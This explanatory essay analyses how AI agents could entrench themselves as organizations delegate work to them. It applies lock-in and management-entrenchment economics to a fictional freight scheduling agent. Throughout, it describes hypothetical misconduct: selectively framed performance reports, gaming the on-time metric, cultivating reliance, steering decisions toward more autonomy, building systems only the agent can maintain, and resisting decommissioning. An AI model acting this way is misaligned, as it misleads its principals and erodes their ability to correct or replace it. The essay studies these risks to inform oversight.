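# How misaligned AI systems could entrench themselves as people delegate more to them

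## What it would mean for an AI system to entrench itself

An AI system entrenches itself when its own behavior makes it harder to remove, or makes people less likely to remove it, whether or not it intends this. This matters because organizations now give AI systems work that people used to do, along with a growing share of the checking and decision-making. If one of those systems turns out to be working toward the wrong goal, the obvious remedy is to switch it off and use something else. Entrenchment makes that harder to do or less likely to happen.

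A fictional freight company with a few hundred trucks uses an AI agent, a program that runs on a large language model and carries out tasks over many steps by itself. The agent writes and maintains the software that matches trucks and drivers to loads. Each month it reports to the operations director on how the scheduling has gone, covering on-time deliveries, fuel and miles driven empty. Each quarter it drafts a recommendation on which decisions it could make without waiting for a dispatcher.

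### Delegation, and the pressure to delegate

The freight company is the agent's principal, the person or organization that an AI system works for, and it has delegated work to the agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how such arrangements fail, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on a user's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which responsibility and accountability should move with the authority and both sides should know the limits of the role. The freight company doesn't meet this standard, because the agent holds much of the authority while the operations director still answers for late deliveries.

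The company handed all of this over without anyone deliberately choosing to, because rival carriers quote prices in seconds and the agent costs less than a night shift of dispatchers. People are under delegation pressure when, as at this company, competition, cost or speed pushes them to hand more work and decisions to AI systems.

The pressure to remove human approval tends to grow as people delegate more. Suppose planning a route used to take 50 minutes and a dispatcher's approval took another 10. Dropping the approval would have saved a sixth of the total time. Once an agent plans the route in one minute, the approval takes up ten of the eleven minutes, and dropping it makes the process eleven times as fast. Requiring the approval now looks unreasonable, even though the dispatcher is no slower than before.

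*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect inside the companies that build the most advanced AI. It divides the handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, which roughly correspond to the freight agent's software, reports and recommendations. By Anthropic's account, sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and its staff read about 50 of them. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Decisions are being handed over more slowly, and people still set the overall direction and give the final go-ahead on consequential steps. AI developers are an extreme case because they expect that an early lead could become permanent,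 a prospect hauliers don't have. Freight companies may not delegate as quickly, but their AI systems can also produce work faster than people can approve it.

### When delegation goes to a misaligned system

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends to pursue. A misaligned system pursues other objectives. It is open to dispute whether a language model pursues anything in the full sense, so it is safer to count a system as misaligned if it acts as if it pursued something other than what its principal wants. The freight company wants goods to arrive soon and cheaply. Without any malice, an agent whose training and feedback depended only on the on-time percentage might raise that percentage by promising later delivery times,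 so that more trucks arrive on time, and by turning down loads to awkward addresses.

The definition of self-entrenchment is broad enough to include innocent cases. Good scheduling also lowers the chance that the company will remove the agent, just as good work protects an employee. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the literature on humans losing influence to AI, goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake, given how flawed human decision-makers are. That seems right if the AI is aligned, but the principal may not know whether it is. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. A company in that position would want to keep the option of changing its mind, which self-entrenchment takes away.

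The entrenchment also has to result from the system's own behavior. If the freight company lays off its dispatchers to save money and later finds that it cannot do without the agent, the company has entrenched the agent. The agent has entrenched itself only to the extent that its code, reports or advice helped bring this about.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, splits the power of human overseers into their capacity to intervene (the switch exists and works) and their propensity to use it. A system can lower the propensity without changing the capacity. Faced with a human veto, an agent may comply, make itself indispensable, influence the overseers, or remove them. Clark argues that even an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare can have a reason to make itself indispensable or influence the overseers, since neither has to hurt anyone. The argument covers only agents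 that treat their goal as settled and expect nothing useful from correction. An agent that expects people to catch its mistakes has a reason to preserve the veto. Clark concedes that nobody has established how common the first kind of agent is.

### Three routes

The freight agent could become indispensable. Suppose it has written a great deal of scheduling code that no employee has ever read, and the dispatchers who used to build each day's schedule by hand have not done so for a year. Skills do fade this way, as in a clinical study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), where doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6% after a few months of working with AI support. The company keeps every legal right to cancel. The obstacle is the switching cost, which is everything the company must spend or lose to move to another system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*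 (2026) makes the general point that an organization can retain legal authority and physical access and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

Would a system ever have an incentive to bring such dependence about? Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works this out for an AI that can only give advice. Let ε be the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. After each exchange it changes to

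(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If every message has η = 0.10 and δ is 0.02, ε climbs from zero and levels off at η/(η + δ), or five sixths: the person ends up following the advice five times out of six. Now give the adviser a reward for the person's approval in each round. Cultivating reliance is an investment, so it pays only if the relationship lasts long enough to collect the return. In Oberman's worked example the best policy never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, and does in sessions of sixteen. The reward is the same in both.

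Oberman calls the reliance equation a caricature, and it leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own. Still, the result holds without any drive to survive anywhere in the system. It requires only approval and a long memory, and the freight agent has both. The result also implies that a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, so an auditor who checked each recommendation for bad advice could find nothing wrong.

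The agent could also shape the measures by which the company judges it. Companies tend to consider removing an agent after seeing bad results, and the operations director gets her numbers from the agent. Without reporting anything false, it could pad the promised delivery times, compare this month with the worst month before it arrived, or lead with fuel figures and put customer complaints near the end. The director may not check the report closely if she is busy and pleased with the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and also when they already thought well of AI.

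Entrenchment is also easier when people already want to delegate. The managers who receive the freight agent's quarterly recommendation would like to give it more autonomy, so a misaligned agent would need to do little to persuade them. A system that selects which options to present and how to frame the trade-offs can steer the choice without saying anything false. The freight agent might offer three plans that differ in price and rollout date but all let it approve loads without a dispatcher. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) traces this kind of influence to older research on framing and defaults. Each decision that moves to the agent also leaves fewer people who are practised at making it and might notice mistakes, which makes the agent harder to replace and its reports harder to check. If the company would have granted the autonomy whatever the agent wrote, though, the agent has benefited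 without entrenching itself. From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether the recommendation made the difference.

### Where the idea comes from

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, set out to replace the picture of a sudden AI takeover with something slower. The essay has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure and does less for the goals they cannot, so that institutions end up reducing reported crime instead of crime. This has happened without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, recounts that under CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime and which feeds into officers' pay and promotion, reported crime in New York was down 80% one year while officers in interviews put the true fall at around 40%. (The source is a podcast, so the figures deserve some caution.)

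The second part of the essay is about patterns that expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do. Training could produce AI systems like this, because training keeps what performs well and performing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not claim to know how often this would happen. Early on, such systems would make themselves useful and look harmless, for instance by giving sensible recommendations so that people consult them more. Much later, one might resist when its owners try to decommission it. Clarke then asked what would stop people from taking the influence back, and gave five answers. Two apply directly to the freight company: people come to depend on the systems and lose the skills to replace them, and the systems oppose the attempt.

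*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Christiano's essay but describes a way people could lose power without any AI seeking influence. It argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people's labor, taxes and cooperation. Once AI does the work more cheaply, that need disappears, and firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. This could happen even if every AI system involved followed its instructions. The 80,000 Hours profile *Gradual disempowerment* gives the example of a corporate board that overrules its AI's strategy and sees the share price plummet because the AI's strategy was better. The board can still vote against the AI, but doing so has become very costly.

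Self-entrenchment combines the misbehaving system from one account with the pressure to delegate from the other. The market has already created demand for delegation, so the freight agent only has to behave in ways that make the delegation hard to undo. This is much easier than escaping onto the internet or defeating its overseers, and each step has a respectable business reason. The combination also falls between two bodies of research. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate under competitive pressure until oversight becomes impractical. Their review of 19 empirical studies covers only the active kind, while Kulveit and colleagues cover only the passive kind.

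The two accounts describe separate problems, even when combined. If every AI system were reliably aligned with its principal, the worry about self-entrenchment would mostly go away, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument would still stand. They think whole economies and states can drift from human interests even while each AI does what its owner asked.

### What exactly becomes entrenched

“Removing the AI” could mean several things at the freight company, and one of them may be easy even if another is close to impossible.

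The freight company might want to get rid of the instance, this particular agent with its three years of notes on which customers pay late and which drivers refuse night runs. Or it might want to get rid of the model, the trained network that produces the agent's outputs and may also run thousands of agents elsewhere. Replacing one does not necessarily replace the other. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that an agent can keep its history when its underlying model changes, although the new model may use the same information differently. So if the company switched to a rival's model but kept the notes, the new model might pick up the old habits from them. If it wiped the notes but kept the model, any misalignment in the model's weights (the numbers set by training) would return with the next instance. Philosophers debate a related question about what counts as one AI mind.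 *Where is the Mind?* (2026) weighs the view that the mind belongs to the running instance against the view that it belongs to the model, which sustains the same character across instances. The company doesn't have to settle that debate, but it does need to know where the fault lies before it decides what to replace.

The company might instead want to stop using AI for scheduling altogether. It could change AI suppliers every quarter and still be unable to do this, because the dispatchers have left and no person can follow the code. AI systems as a class have then become entrenched, and this is the kind of entrenchment that Kulveit and colleagues argue about. Competition among suppliers protects the company from dependence on any single model, but it doesn't reduce dependence on the class and probably deepens it. An agent's self-interest also explains less of this kind of entrenchment, because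 code that any AI system but no human can maintain is as useful to a successor as to the incumbent it would replace.

There are four competing views of AI entrenchment. The first is that it is ordinary vendor lock-in, in which a customer stays with a supplier because leaving is too expensive, and that the AI's own behavior adds nothing new. The second is that an AI agent can act as entrenched managers do, steering the organization toward work that only the agent can run. The third is that entrenchment requires no intent, because the systems and behaviors that people find hard to remove are the ones that stay in use and spread. The fourth is that AI systems are too easy to replace to become entrenched, since rival models are plentiful and can take over one another's work.

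## The view that this is ordinary vendor lock-in

Customers were getting stuck with suppliers long before anyone sold AI. In the 1970s, US federal agencies buying another mainframe computer tended to return to their existing vendor, though the computers had no goals of their own. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of research on customers who cannot easily switch suppliers, describes a study by Greenstein that found this tendency even after controlling for other reasons why an agency and a vendor might suit each other.

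On the first view, the freight company is in the same position as those agencies. It has spent money fitting itself to one supplier's product and would have to spend it again to leave, so the supplier can charge it more. Any profit from this goes to the seller, not the agent. Economists have had a theory of how this works since the 1970s, as part of a wider theory of why firms make some things and buy others. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) counted more than 800 empirical tests of the wider theory by 2006 and called the results broadly corroborative. None of those tests involved an AI agent. Williamson also warned that economists can invoke some cost of doing business to explain almost anything after the fact, so the theory is only useful if it makes definite predictions.

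### Investments that pay off with only one partner

The theory starts from asset specificity, which is how much value an investment loses when its owner uses it with anyone but the current partner. Williamson lists six sources of specificity: physical design, learned skills, location, capacity built for one customer, brand name, and timing. The freight company has plenty of specificity from learned skills, since its staff have spent three years learning what the agent gets wrong. It also has specificity from timing, because a schedule for Tuesday's trucks is worthless on Wednesday.

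Some specificity exists from the first day, and some builds up as people learn on the job. Either way, a buyer who starts with many bidders ends up with few. The freight company could once choose among several sellers on equal terms, but at renewal one of them has a three-year head start.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press to show how much the head start can be worth. The press owner prints for a publisher at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the owner could earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day by moving it elsewhere. The remaining $3,000 is the quasi-rent, which is what the press earns beyond the minimum needed to keep it running where it is. A second publisher would pay $3,500 a day to use the press on the same site. The first publisher can therefore threaten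 to cut its payment almost to $3,500, which puts $2,000 a day at risk for the owner. The owner needs the full $5,500 to recover the cost of buying the press, but has already paid for it and would be better off accepting the cut than leaving. Using a partner's sunk, specific investment to extract better terms is called hold-up.

In that example the supplier is the victim. The supplier is also the victim in the standard example in Klein (2009), *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, where Fisher Body built plants to make car bodies for General Motors, which could then threaten to stop buying. With AI, the customer does much of the adapting, so the supplier can be the one making the threat. Klein, Crawford and Alchian recognize this possibility too, noting that a press owner could claim breakdowns or high maintenance costs to get more money out of a newspaper that has no other way to print tonight's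 edition. They suggest this is why newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can more easily delay a printing, generally don't.

Freight scheduling is closer to newspapers than to books. Instead of raising its price, an AI seller could tighten usage limits or substitute a cheaper model, and the customer would struggle to prove that the service had got worse. Customers may also get very little notice. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion piece from August 2026, describes organizations losing access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models seemingly overnight, in an episode involving export controls. The episode showed how exposed those customers were, although it was not a case of hold-up.

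Hold-up does not require a monopoly. Even with fifty equally good sellers to choose from, the freight company would still have adapted to only one of them. The AI agent market is, however, concentrated. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of it worldwide in May 2026, according to *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an opinion from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence.

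### What the seller can charge

Suppose a firm has spent $100,000 fitting its processes to one AI system. A rival system is exactly as good and costs $60,000 a year, but the firm would have to spend another $100,000 to adapt its processes to it. The firm expects to need the service for four more years and, for simplicity, values a dollar in year four the same as a dollar today.

Leaving costs 100 + 4 × 60, or 340. Staying at a yearly price of P costs 4P, so the firm stays until P passes 85. The incumbent's seller can therefore charge up to 25 a year more than the rival before the firm leaves. The first 100 appears nowhere in the calculation because the firm has lost it whatever it does. In general, the largest premium is

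m = S/T − q,

where S is the switching cost, T is the number of years and q is how much better the rival is per year, in money.

*The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres, raises the concern that a competitor will have to be dramatically better, not just marginally better, to win over a company that has built its operations around one model. In this example, "dramatically" means by more than 25 a year. Suppose the incumbent is misaligned, and its habit of turning down awkward loads loses the firm 20 a year. The firm could know this and still be right to keep the system, since leaving would cost 100 and save only 80 over four years. The seller could even add a premium of up to 5 a year. The best argument for the lock-in view is that ordinary switching costs can keep a misaligned system in place when the system has done nothing to create them.

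The figure of 25 is based on a price fixed for four years. If the seller can reset the price each year, a firm that has paid 25 extra in the first year still faces a switching cost of 100, but has only three years left to spread it over. The seller can then charge 33 extra in the second year, 50 in the third and 100 in the fourth. A firm that expected each new price to last would pay about 208 extra in all, more than twice the cost of leaving at the start. A firm that expected these increases would leave immediately or insist on a fixed price.

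Sellers also have reasons to charge less than they could. Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, points out that both parties lose something if the relationship ends, although each keeps its own profits, so neither readily agrees to change the terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian add that a seller who exploits one customer may lose future business. The premium of 25 is a ceiling, and a seller may charge much less.

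### The discount before the contract

Before the firm signed, it was not locked in, and sellers who expected to charge it a premium later would have competed for its business. Farrell and Klemperer show this with a model of two identical sellers and two periods. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching sellers costs the customer s. In the second period the incumbent charges c₂ + s, the most it can charge without losing the customer. Both sellers anticipate this, so they bid the first-period price down to c₁ − s. The customer pays c₁ + c₂ in total, the same as if switching were free.

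In the AI example, each seller would give up as much as 100 to win the contract, perhaps through a cheap first year or free engineers to install the system. If the winner gave up the full 100, the later premium would only recover that amount. If it gave up 60, it would keep 40, or 10 a year. So a high price in year three doesn't alone show that the customer got a bad deal overall.

Customers usually get back only part of what sellers gain from locking them in. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that most models predict higher profits for sellers when switching is costly. Sellers concentrate on their existing customers and do not compete hard for each other's. Buyers who expect prices to rise later are also less attracted by a low price now. He concedes that there is little convincing field evidence for this prediction, though the few laboratory experiments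 support it. Some of what sellers spend to win customers also goes to marketing that does not benefit those customers.

Low entry prices also affect how much people buy. In Klemperer's example, selling printers below cost and ink at a high price leads people to buy too many printers and print too little. A cheap first year of an AI agent could lead the freight company to hand over more work than it would at the full price. The discount would then create part of the pressure on the company to delegate, and that part would ease only after the dispatchers had gone.

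Starting with low prices and raising them later works best when the seller can charge old and new customers differently. Many businesses reach a model through an API, which lets their own software call the seller's model, and pay by the amount of text it processes. If the seller has one public price list, it can't charge the freight company an extra 25 without also putting off new customers, so it has to settle on a price in between. A large customer with an individually negotiated contract doesn't have that protection.

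### What the firm would have to rebuild

The switching cost of 100 has several parts. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, mentions retraining models, evaluating them again, adapting core parts of an application, rebuilding engineering workflows and retraining staff. The seller controls only some of the assets behind these costs.

| Asset | Why it is worth less with another system | Who usually holds it |
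|---|---|---|
| Prompts, the standing instructions to the agent | Staff have adjusted the wording to suit one model | The buyer |
| Memory, the agent's notes and past exchanges | Another model may use it badly, or the seller may not export it | The seller, if it is on the seller's servers; otherwise the buyer |
| Tool connections, for example to billing and maps | They may fit only one seller's interface | The seller for its own connectors, the buyer for those it built; nobody owns an open standard |
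| Fine-tuning, extra training on the firm's own examples | The adjusted weights do not carry over to a different model | The buyer has the examples; the seller of a closed model has the weights |
| Staff habits | People know this system's strengths and typical mistakes | Nobody; employees take them along when they leave |
| Evaluation data, test cases and past results | Old scores describe the old system | The buyer, unless it is only in the seller's software |

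How much an agent's memory locks in a user depends on where it is stored. Tech Policy Press' *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* describes an open-source agent that keeps its memory, preferences and connections on the user's own machine, so the user can change the underlying model with a one-line command. When the same memory is stored on a seller's platform, it can give the user a reason to stay. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) calls this a "context flywheel", in which each conversation or uploaded file improves the results, better results attract more use, and the accumulated data stays on the platform. The paper recommends open standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data.

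Owning the notes does not guarantee that another model can use them well. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) points out that a memory store may grow for years while the models that read it change much sooner, and that copying the store is not always enough to move it. For instance, a short summary may leave out evidence that the next model needs.

Exit rules could oblige a seller to hand over the memory, but they could not transfer a dispatcher's sense of when the agent is about to send a truck into a blizzard. Such knowledge makes switching harder even though the seller is withholding nothing. Evaluation data can make switching easier. If the freight company has kept records of a thousand difficult loads, along with good solutions to them, it can test a rival on them before committing itself.

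The cost of switching may also be falling. The Autorité found that customers often use several AI agents side by side, which limits lock-in, although moving data between them remains difficult. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI will take over the work of migration, leaving lock-in only where valuable context cannot be exported or business partners refuse to move. If the switching cost fell from 100 to 20, the largest premium the seller could charge would fall from 25 a year to 5.

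### A product with no conduct of its own

In all of these models, only people and companies act, and Williamson treats opportunism as a trait of human actors. The theory allows for sellers who deliberately raise switching costs. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors could not sell compatible blades. Gillette made that decision, whereas the freight agent itself helps determine the switching cost, because it writes the code that the company would have to replace.

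People who see this as ordinary vendor lock-in can reply that a seller can train an agent to serve the seller. The agent might recommend features that no rival offers, store its notes in a format that is hard to export, or encourage customers to renew. This would still be ordinary lock-in, though with a product that can persuade its customers. The UK Competition and Markets Authority, in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), warns that an agent may not be a “faithful servant” and may steer people toward products that are more profitable but suit them less well. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect agents controlled by the big platforms to tighten lock-in, and argue for agents that users control instead.

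Some experimental evidence suggests that AI products can favor a commercial sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models. Adding a request of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) to the user's side of the conversation removed the effect in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. The experiments concerned shopping advice, so they don't show that a model will argue for its own renewal. They do suggest that a customer can sometimes remove a bias with a short request, but the operations director would first have to suspect one.

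An agent trained to favor its seller in this way would be misaligned with the freight company, and it could well entrench itself. People who hold the first view can accept both points. They argue that the seller has the motive and gets the money, so the familiar remedies apply: contracts, competition law and consumer protection. Their view can even cover behavior that nobody planned. If training for approval produced an agent that builds up its users' reliance, as in Oberman's model, the seller would still collect the premium and would have little reason to investigate.

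The lock-in explanation works less well when no seller profits from the customer's dependence. Suppose the freight company downloads a model whose weights are freely available and runs it on its own computers. No seller can then raise the price, which is the protection newspaper publishers got by buying their own presses. If the company still can't remove the agent because nobody else understands the code it has written, no supplier profits from the extra cost. Klein, Crawford and Alchian noticed a similar problem with employees. A company that owns a machine can fire an employee who maintains it badly, but owning the machine is not enough if only that employee knows how to maintain it. They set the case aside to concentrate on physical assets. Shleifer and Vishny later developed a theory of a similar case, in which managers make themselves expensive to replace.

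## The view that an AI agent can act like an entrenched manager

Shleifer and Vishny (1989) argue in *Management Entrenchment* that people who value their jobs have a reason to spend their employer's resources on making themselves irreplaceable. Their theory is mostly about chief executives, but they also give the example of a secretary who is hard to fire because nobody else can work out how the files are ordered. On the second view of AI entrenchment, an agent that designs a company's software and records is in the secretary's position, and it could make itself irreplaceable even if no seller profits from this.

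Shleifer and Vishny's main example is a railroad with plenty of spare cash. Its chief executive can spend the cash on upgrading the railroad or pay it out to shareholders, who would be better off with the payout. If he is the best available person to run a railroad, he may upgrade it anyway, because his skill matters more when the railroad has more assets to manage. Shleifer and Vishny call this a manager-specific investment, one whose assets are worth more under the present manager than under any replacement. Managers invest too much in this way because they are spending the shareholders' money, whereas people who fear hold-up tend to invest too little of their own money in a relationship.

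### How the manager gains

Let I be the number of units the manager invests in, p the cost of each unit, and a his ability to run the resulting assets. B(I) is the profit that the assets earn per unit of ability, and it grows more slowly as I increases. Before the manager's pay, the firm is worth

aB(I) − pI.

Under a replacement with ability r, who could add a further investment J, it would be worth

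rB(I + J) − p(I + J).

Shleifer and Vishny assume that the manager is better than the replacement at running these assets, so a is greater than r, and that the investment is irreversible, so J cannot be negative. The replacement would have wanted fewer of these assets and therefore adds none. The gap between the two values is then (a − r)B(I). It does not include the cost pI because the firm has already spent that money, whoever is in charge.

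The manager negotiates his pay after making the investment. His pay is a function f of the gap, so the more the firm would lose by replacing him, the more he can ask for. If he also owns a share β of the firm, he does best for himself where

β[aB′(I) − p] + (1 − β)f′(a − r)B′(I) = 0.

Here B′(I) is the profit per unit of ability from one more unit of investment, and f′ is the share of any increase in the gap that the manager receives as pay. A manager who cared only about the firm's value before pay would stop investing when aB′(I) equals p. This manager invests past that point because the second term is positive.

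Suppose that B(I) = 2√I, the manager's ability is 1.2, the replacement's is 1.0, and each unit costs 0.1, with all money in millions of dollars. The manager owns a fifth of the firm and his pay is half the gap. B′(I) is then 1/√I, and the firm's value before pay is highest where 1.2/√I = 0.1, at 144 units. The manager's own condition is

0.2(1.2/√I − 0.1) + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2/√I = 0,

which gives √I = 16, or 256 units.

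| | Value-maximizing investment | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Units of investment | 144 | 256 |
| Value under the manager, before pay | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Value under a replacement, before pay | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Manager's pay | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| What the owners keep | 12.0 | 9.6 |

The extra 112 units cost 11.2 and bring in only 9.6. The manager's pay rises by 0.8, but his shares lose value, so he gains only 0.32 overall while the other owners lose 1.92. Shleifer and Vishny warn that managers can cause very large waste for fairly small gains.

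Once the 256 units are in place, though, the board is right to keep him, because the owners have 9.6 with him and would have at most 6.4 without him. A board that foresaw this would have stopped him at 121 units, below even the value-maximizing 144, because the owners would then have kept 12.1 after paying him.

This depends on the investment being hard to reverse. If a replacement could sell unwanted assets for what they cost, he would cut the investment to 100 units and the firm would be worth 10 under him, however much his predecessor had bought. Buying 256 units instead of 144 would then shrink the gap from 4.4 to 2.8 and reduce the manager's pay, so he would choose 144. Shleifer and Vishny point out that hiring many workers is a poor way for a manager to entrench himself, since a successor can fire them. Building a specialized plant that can be sold only at a heavy loss is much more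 effective.

The board's leniency also matters. Shleifer and Vishny use C for the shortfall the board will tolerate, so it fires the manager only if a replacement would earn the company more than C in addition. C is zero in the example, but it may be large in real companies, and managers can increase it directly, for instance by influencing who joins the board.

### Promises that depend on one person

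Managers can also entrench themselves through promises. A written contract binds the company even after the manager leaves. An implicit contract, such as an understanding that a good engineer will be promoted next year, may rest on the engineer's trust in one manager. Shleifer and Vishny argue that managers therefore have a reason to leave promises unwritten even when writing them down would cost nothing. Their example is Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left. Ross was one of the highest-paid chief executives in the United States.

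This may explain why share prices sometimes jump when an executive dies suddenly, even at companies where firing the same person would have hurt shareholders. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that the company inherits many of a dead executive's relationships and no longer has to pay for them, whereas a fired executive can take them elsewhere.

### Putting an agent in the manager's place

The freight agent makes the same kind of choices as the railroad executive. It could store delivery histories in standard tables that any scheduling program can read, or in long notes in its own shorthand. It could build one simple program, or dozens of small ones that exchange messages in a format it invented. The schedules might be equally good either way, and the company pays for the work.

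| In the theory | For a manager | For the freight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, I | Railroad track, a specialized plant | The software designs, data formats and records it chooses |
| Unit cost, p | Shareholders' money | Computing and staff time that the company pays for |
| Abilities, a and r | Skill at running these assets | How well it uses its own code and notes, and how well a successor would |
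| Irreversibility | Plant that sells only at a loss | Whatever the company cannot cheaply convert or reuse |
| Pay, f | Salary, perks, freedom to choose projects | Wider permissions, more computing, continued use |
| Ownership share, β | Shares in the firm | How far its objective tracks the company's results |
| Leniency, C | A passive board | How much worse than a rival it can be before the company acts |

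The difference between a and r matters most here. When a equals r, as it would for code that any AI model can maintain, the second term of the equation disappears and investment returns to 144. But a and r would differ for notes in a private shorthand, because a rival may misread them.

Newer models may also become better than the agent at routing, so that r is greater than a. Shleifer and Vishny expect a manager in this position to move into other work. In their example, a marketing expert manages a company that now needs a cost-cutter, so he buys a business with well-known brands to make his skills matter again. The freight agent might likewise propose to take over customer complaints, where three years of notes about customers still give it an advantage.

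Unwritten promises probably give an agent less leverage than they gave Ross. The freight agent might promise a regular shipper space before Christmas in return for flexible pickups in summer, without putting it in a contract. If the company switches the agent off, the agent can't take the shipper to a competitor, so its removal is more like an executive's death than a firing. The company inherits the promise, if it can find out what it was.

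In this theory, boards let managers overinvest because they know too little to judge the investment or because they approve of the general strategy. The operations director is in a similar position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a "measurability gap" between how much of an agent's performance machine-readable metrics capture and how well people can verify the work. The director sees on-time deliveries in every monthly report but sees the cost of converting the agent's notes only when the company tries to replace the agent. The paper also cites research by Athey and colleagues in which workers put less effort into learning relevant facts when an AI frequently makes the decision. If that happens at the freight company, C will rise even if the agent does nothing to raise it.

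### An agent that draws no wage

Managers want to keep their jobs, but it isn't obvious that an AI agent wants anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so it lacks the usual reason agents stray from their principals' wishes, such as a taste for leisure, perks or empire-building. Its objective can still go wrong, as when an agent told to resolve tickets quickly closes them unresolved. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that the problem with AI agents is often competence, whereas with human agents it is usually motivation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues the opposite, citing evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals such as survival and will deceive people to achieve them.

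Shleifer and Vishny's theory can accommodate much of this disagreement because it leaves the manager's final aims open. It explains how managers would position themselves to get what they want, whether that is wealth, fame or perks. What a manager gains from entrenchment can therefore be freedom of action instead of salary. If the freight agent acts to raise the on-time percentage, sole control over which loads to accept would help it do so, and being hard to replace would help it get that control.

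The agent's behavior must still respond to what it would gain by being hard to replace. If it doesn't, f′ is effectively zero and the equation gives 144 units again. That would describe an agent that completes each task as asked and does nothing to affect whether it is still in use next quarter. An agent that does respond must also look far enough ahead, like the adviser in Oberman's model, because the investment comes before the reward.

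The usual way to align a manager's interests with the owners' is to give him shares. In the example, raising his stake from a fifth to a half would cut his investment from 256 units to 169. Kolt doubts that anything like this will work on AI agents, because it would require giving them some notion of self-interest, which might make the alignment problem worse. The nearest equivalent is an objective that tracks the company's goals. If β were zero, the equation would put no upper limit on the investment, and the company would have to impose one.

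Unlike an executive, an agent can also be one of many copies. The freight company could replace its agent with another instance of the same model and hand over the notes. Since the copy is just as able, a equals r and the original gains no advantage over it. The original might not need an advantage, either. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines one running thread of a future Claude model that examines its own goals, infers that any exact copy would share them, and is content to branch itself. An agent like that would have a reason to make its model hard to replace, but no particular reason to protect its own instance.

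An AI developer can try to change a system's aims through retraining while keeping its skills, whereas a board can only keep a manager or fire him. The freight company may not have the option of retraining if it rents a closed model and the seller controls the training.

Researchers have argued before about whether economists' work on unreliable agents is useful for understanding AI. Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that Christiano's scenario does not fit the large literature on agency failures, in which agents can earn extra when their principals can't see all that they know and do. Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, replied that economists have studied very different situations and have rarely considered agents more intelligent than their principals. Supporters of the entrenched-manager view can't rely too heavily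 on that reply, because it would also count against applying Shleifer and Vishny's theory to AI. Economics gives them a better answer to Hanson, which is that an agent's gain can be a poor guide to other people's losses. In the example, the manager gains 0.32 while the other owners lose 1.92.

### Evidence from real companies

Boards seem to keep chief executives for too long. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) models boards that gradually learn how good their chief executive is. The model matches the low rate of actual firings only if the average board behaves as if replacing a chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this amount to entrenchment and estimates that removing entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3%, all else being equal. Shareholders may have knowingly accepted some entrenchment, for instance by appointing a friendly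 board to attract a talented executive.

*Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (Lyman, 2025) extended this work with data on 3,627 North American firms, which fired about 3% of their chief executives a year. Ending entrenchment would cut average pay by an estimated 9.1%. Boards also learn slowly, with about 40% of their initial uncertainty about an executive remaining after 15 years. The freight company can learn faster by testing rival agents on past loads.

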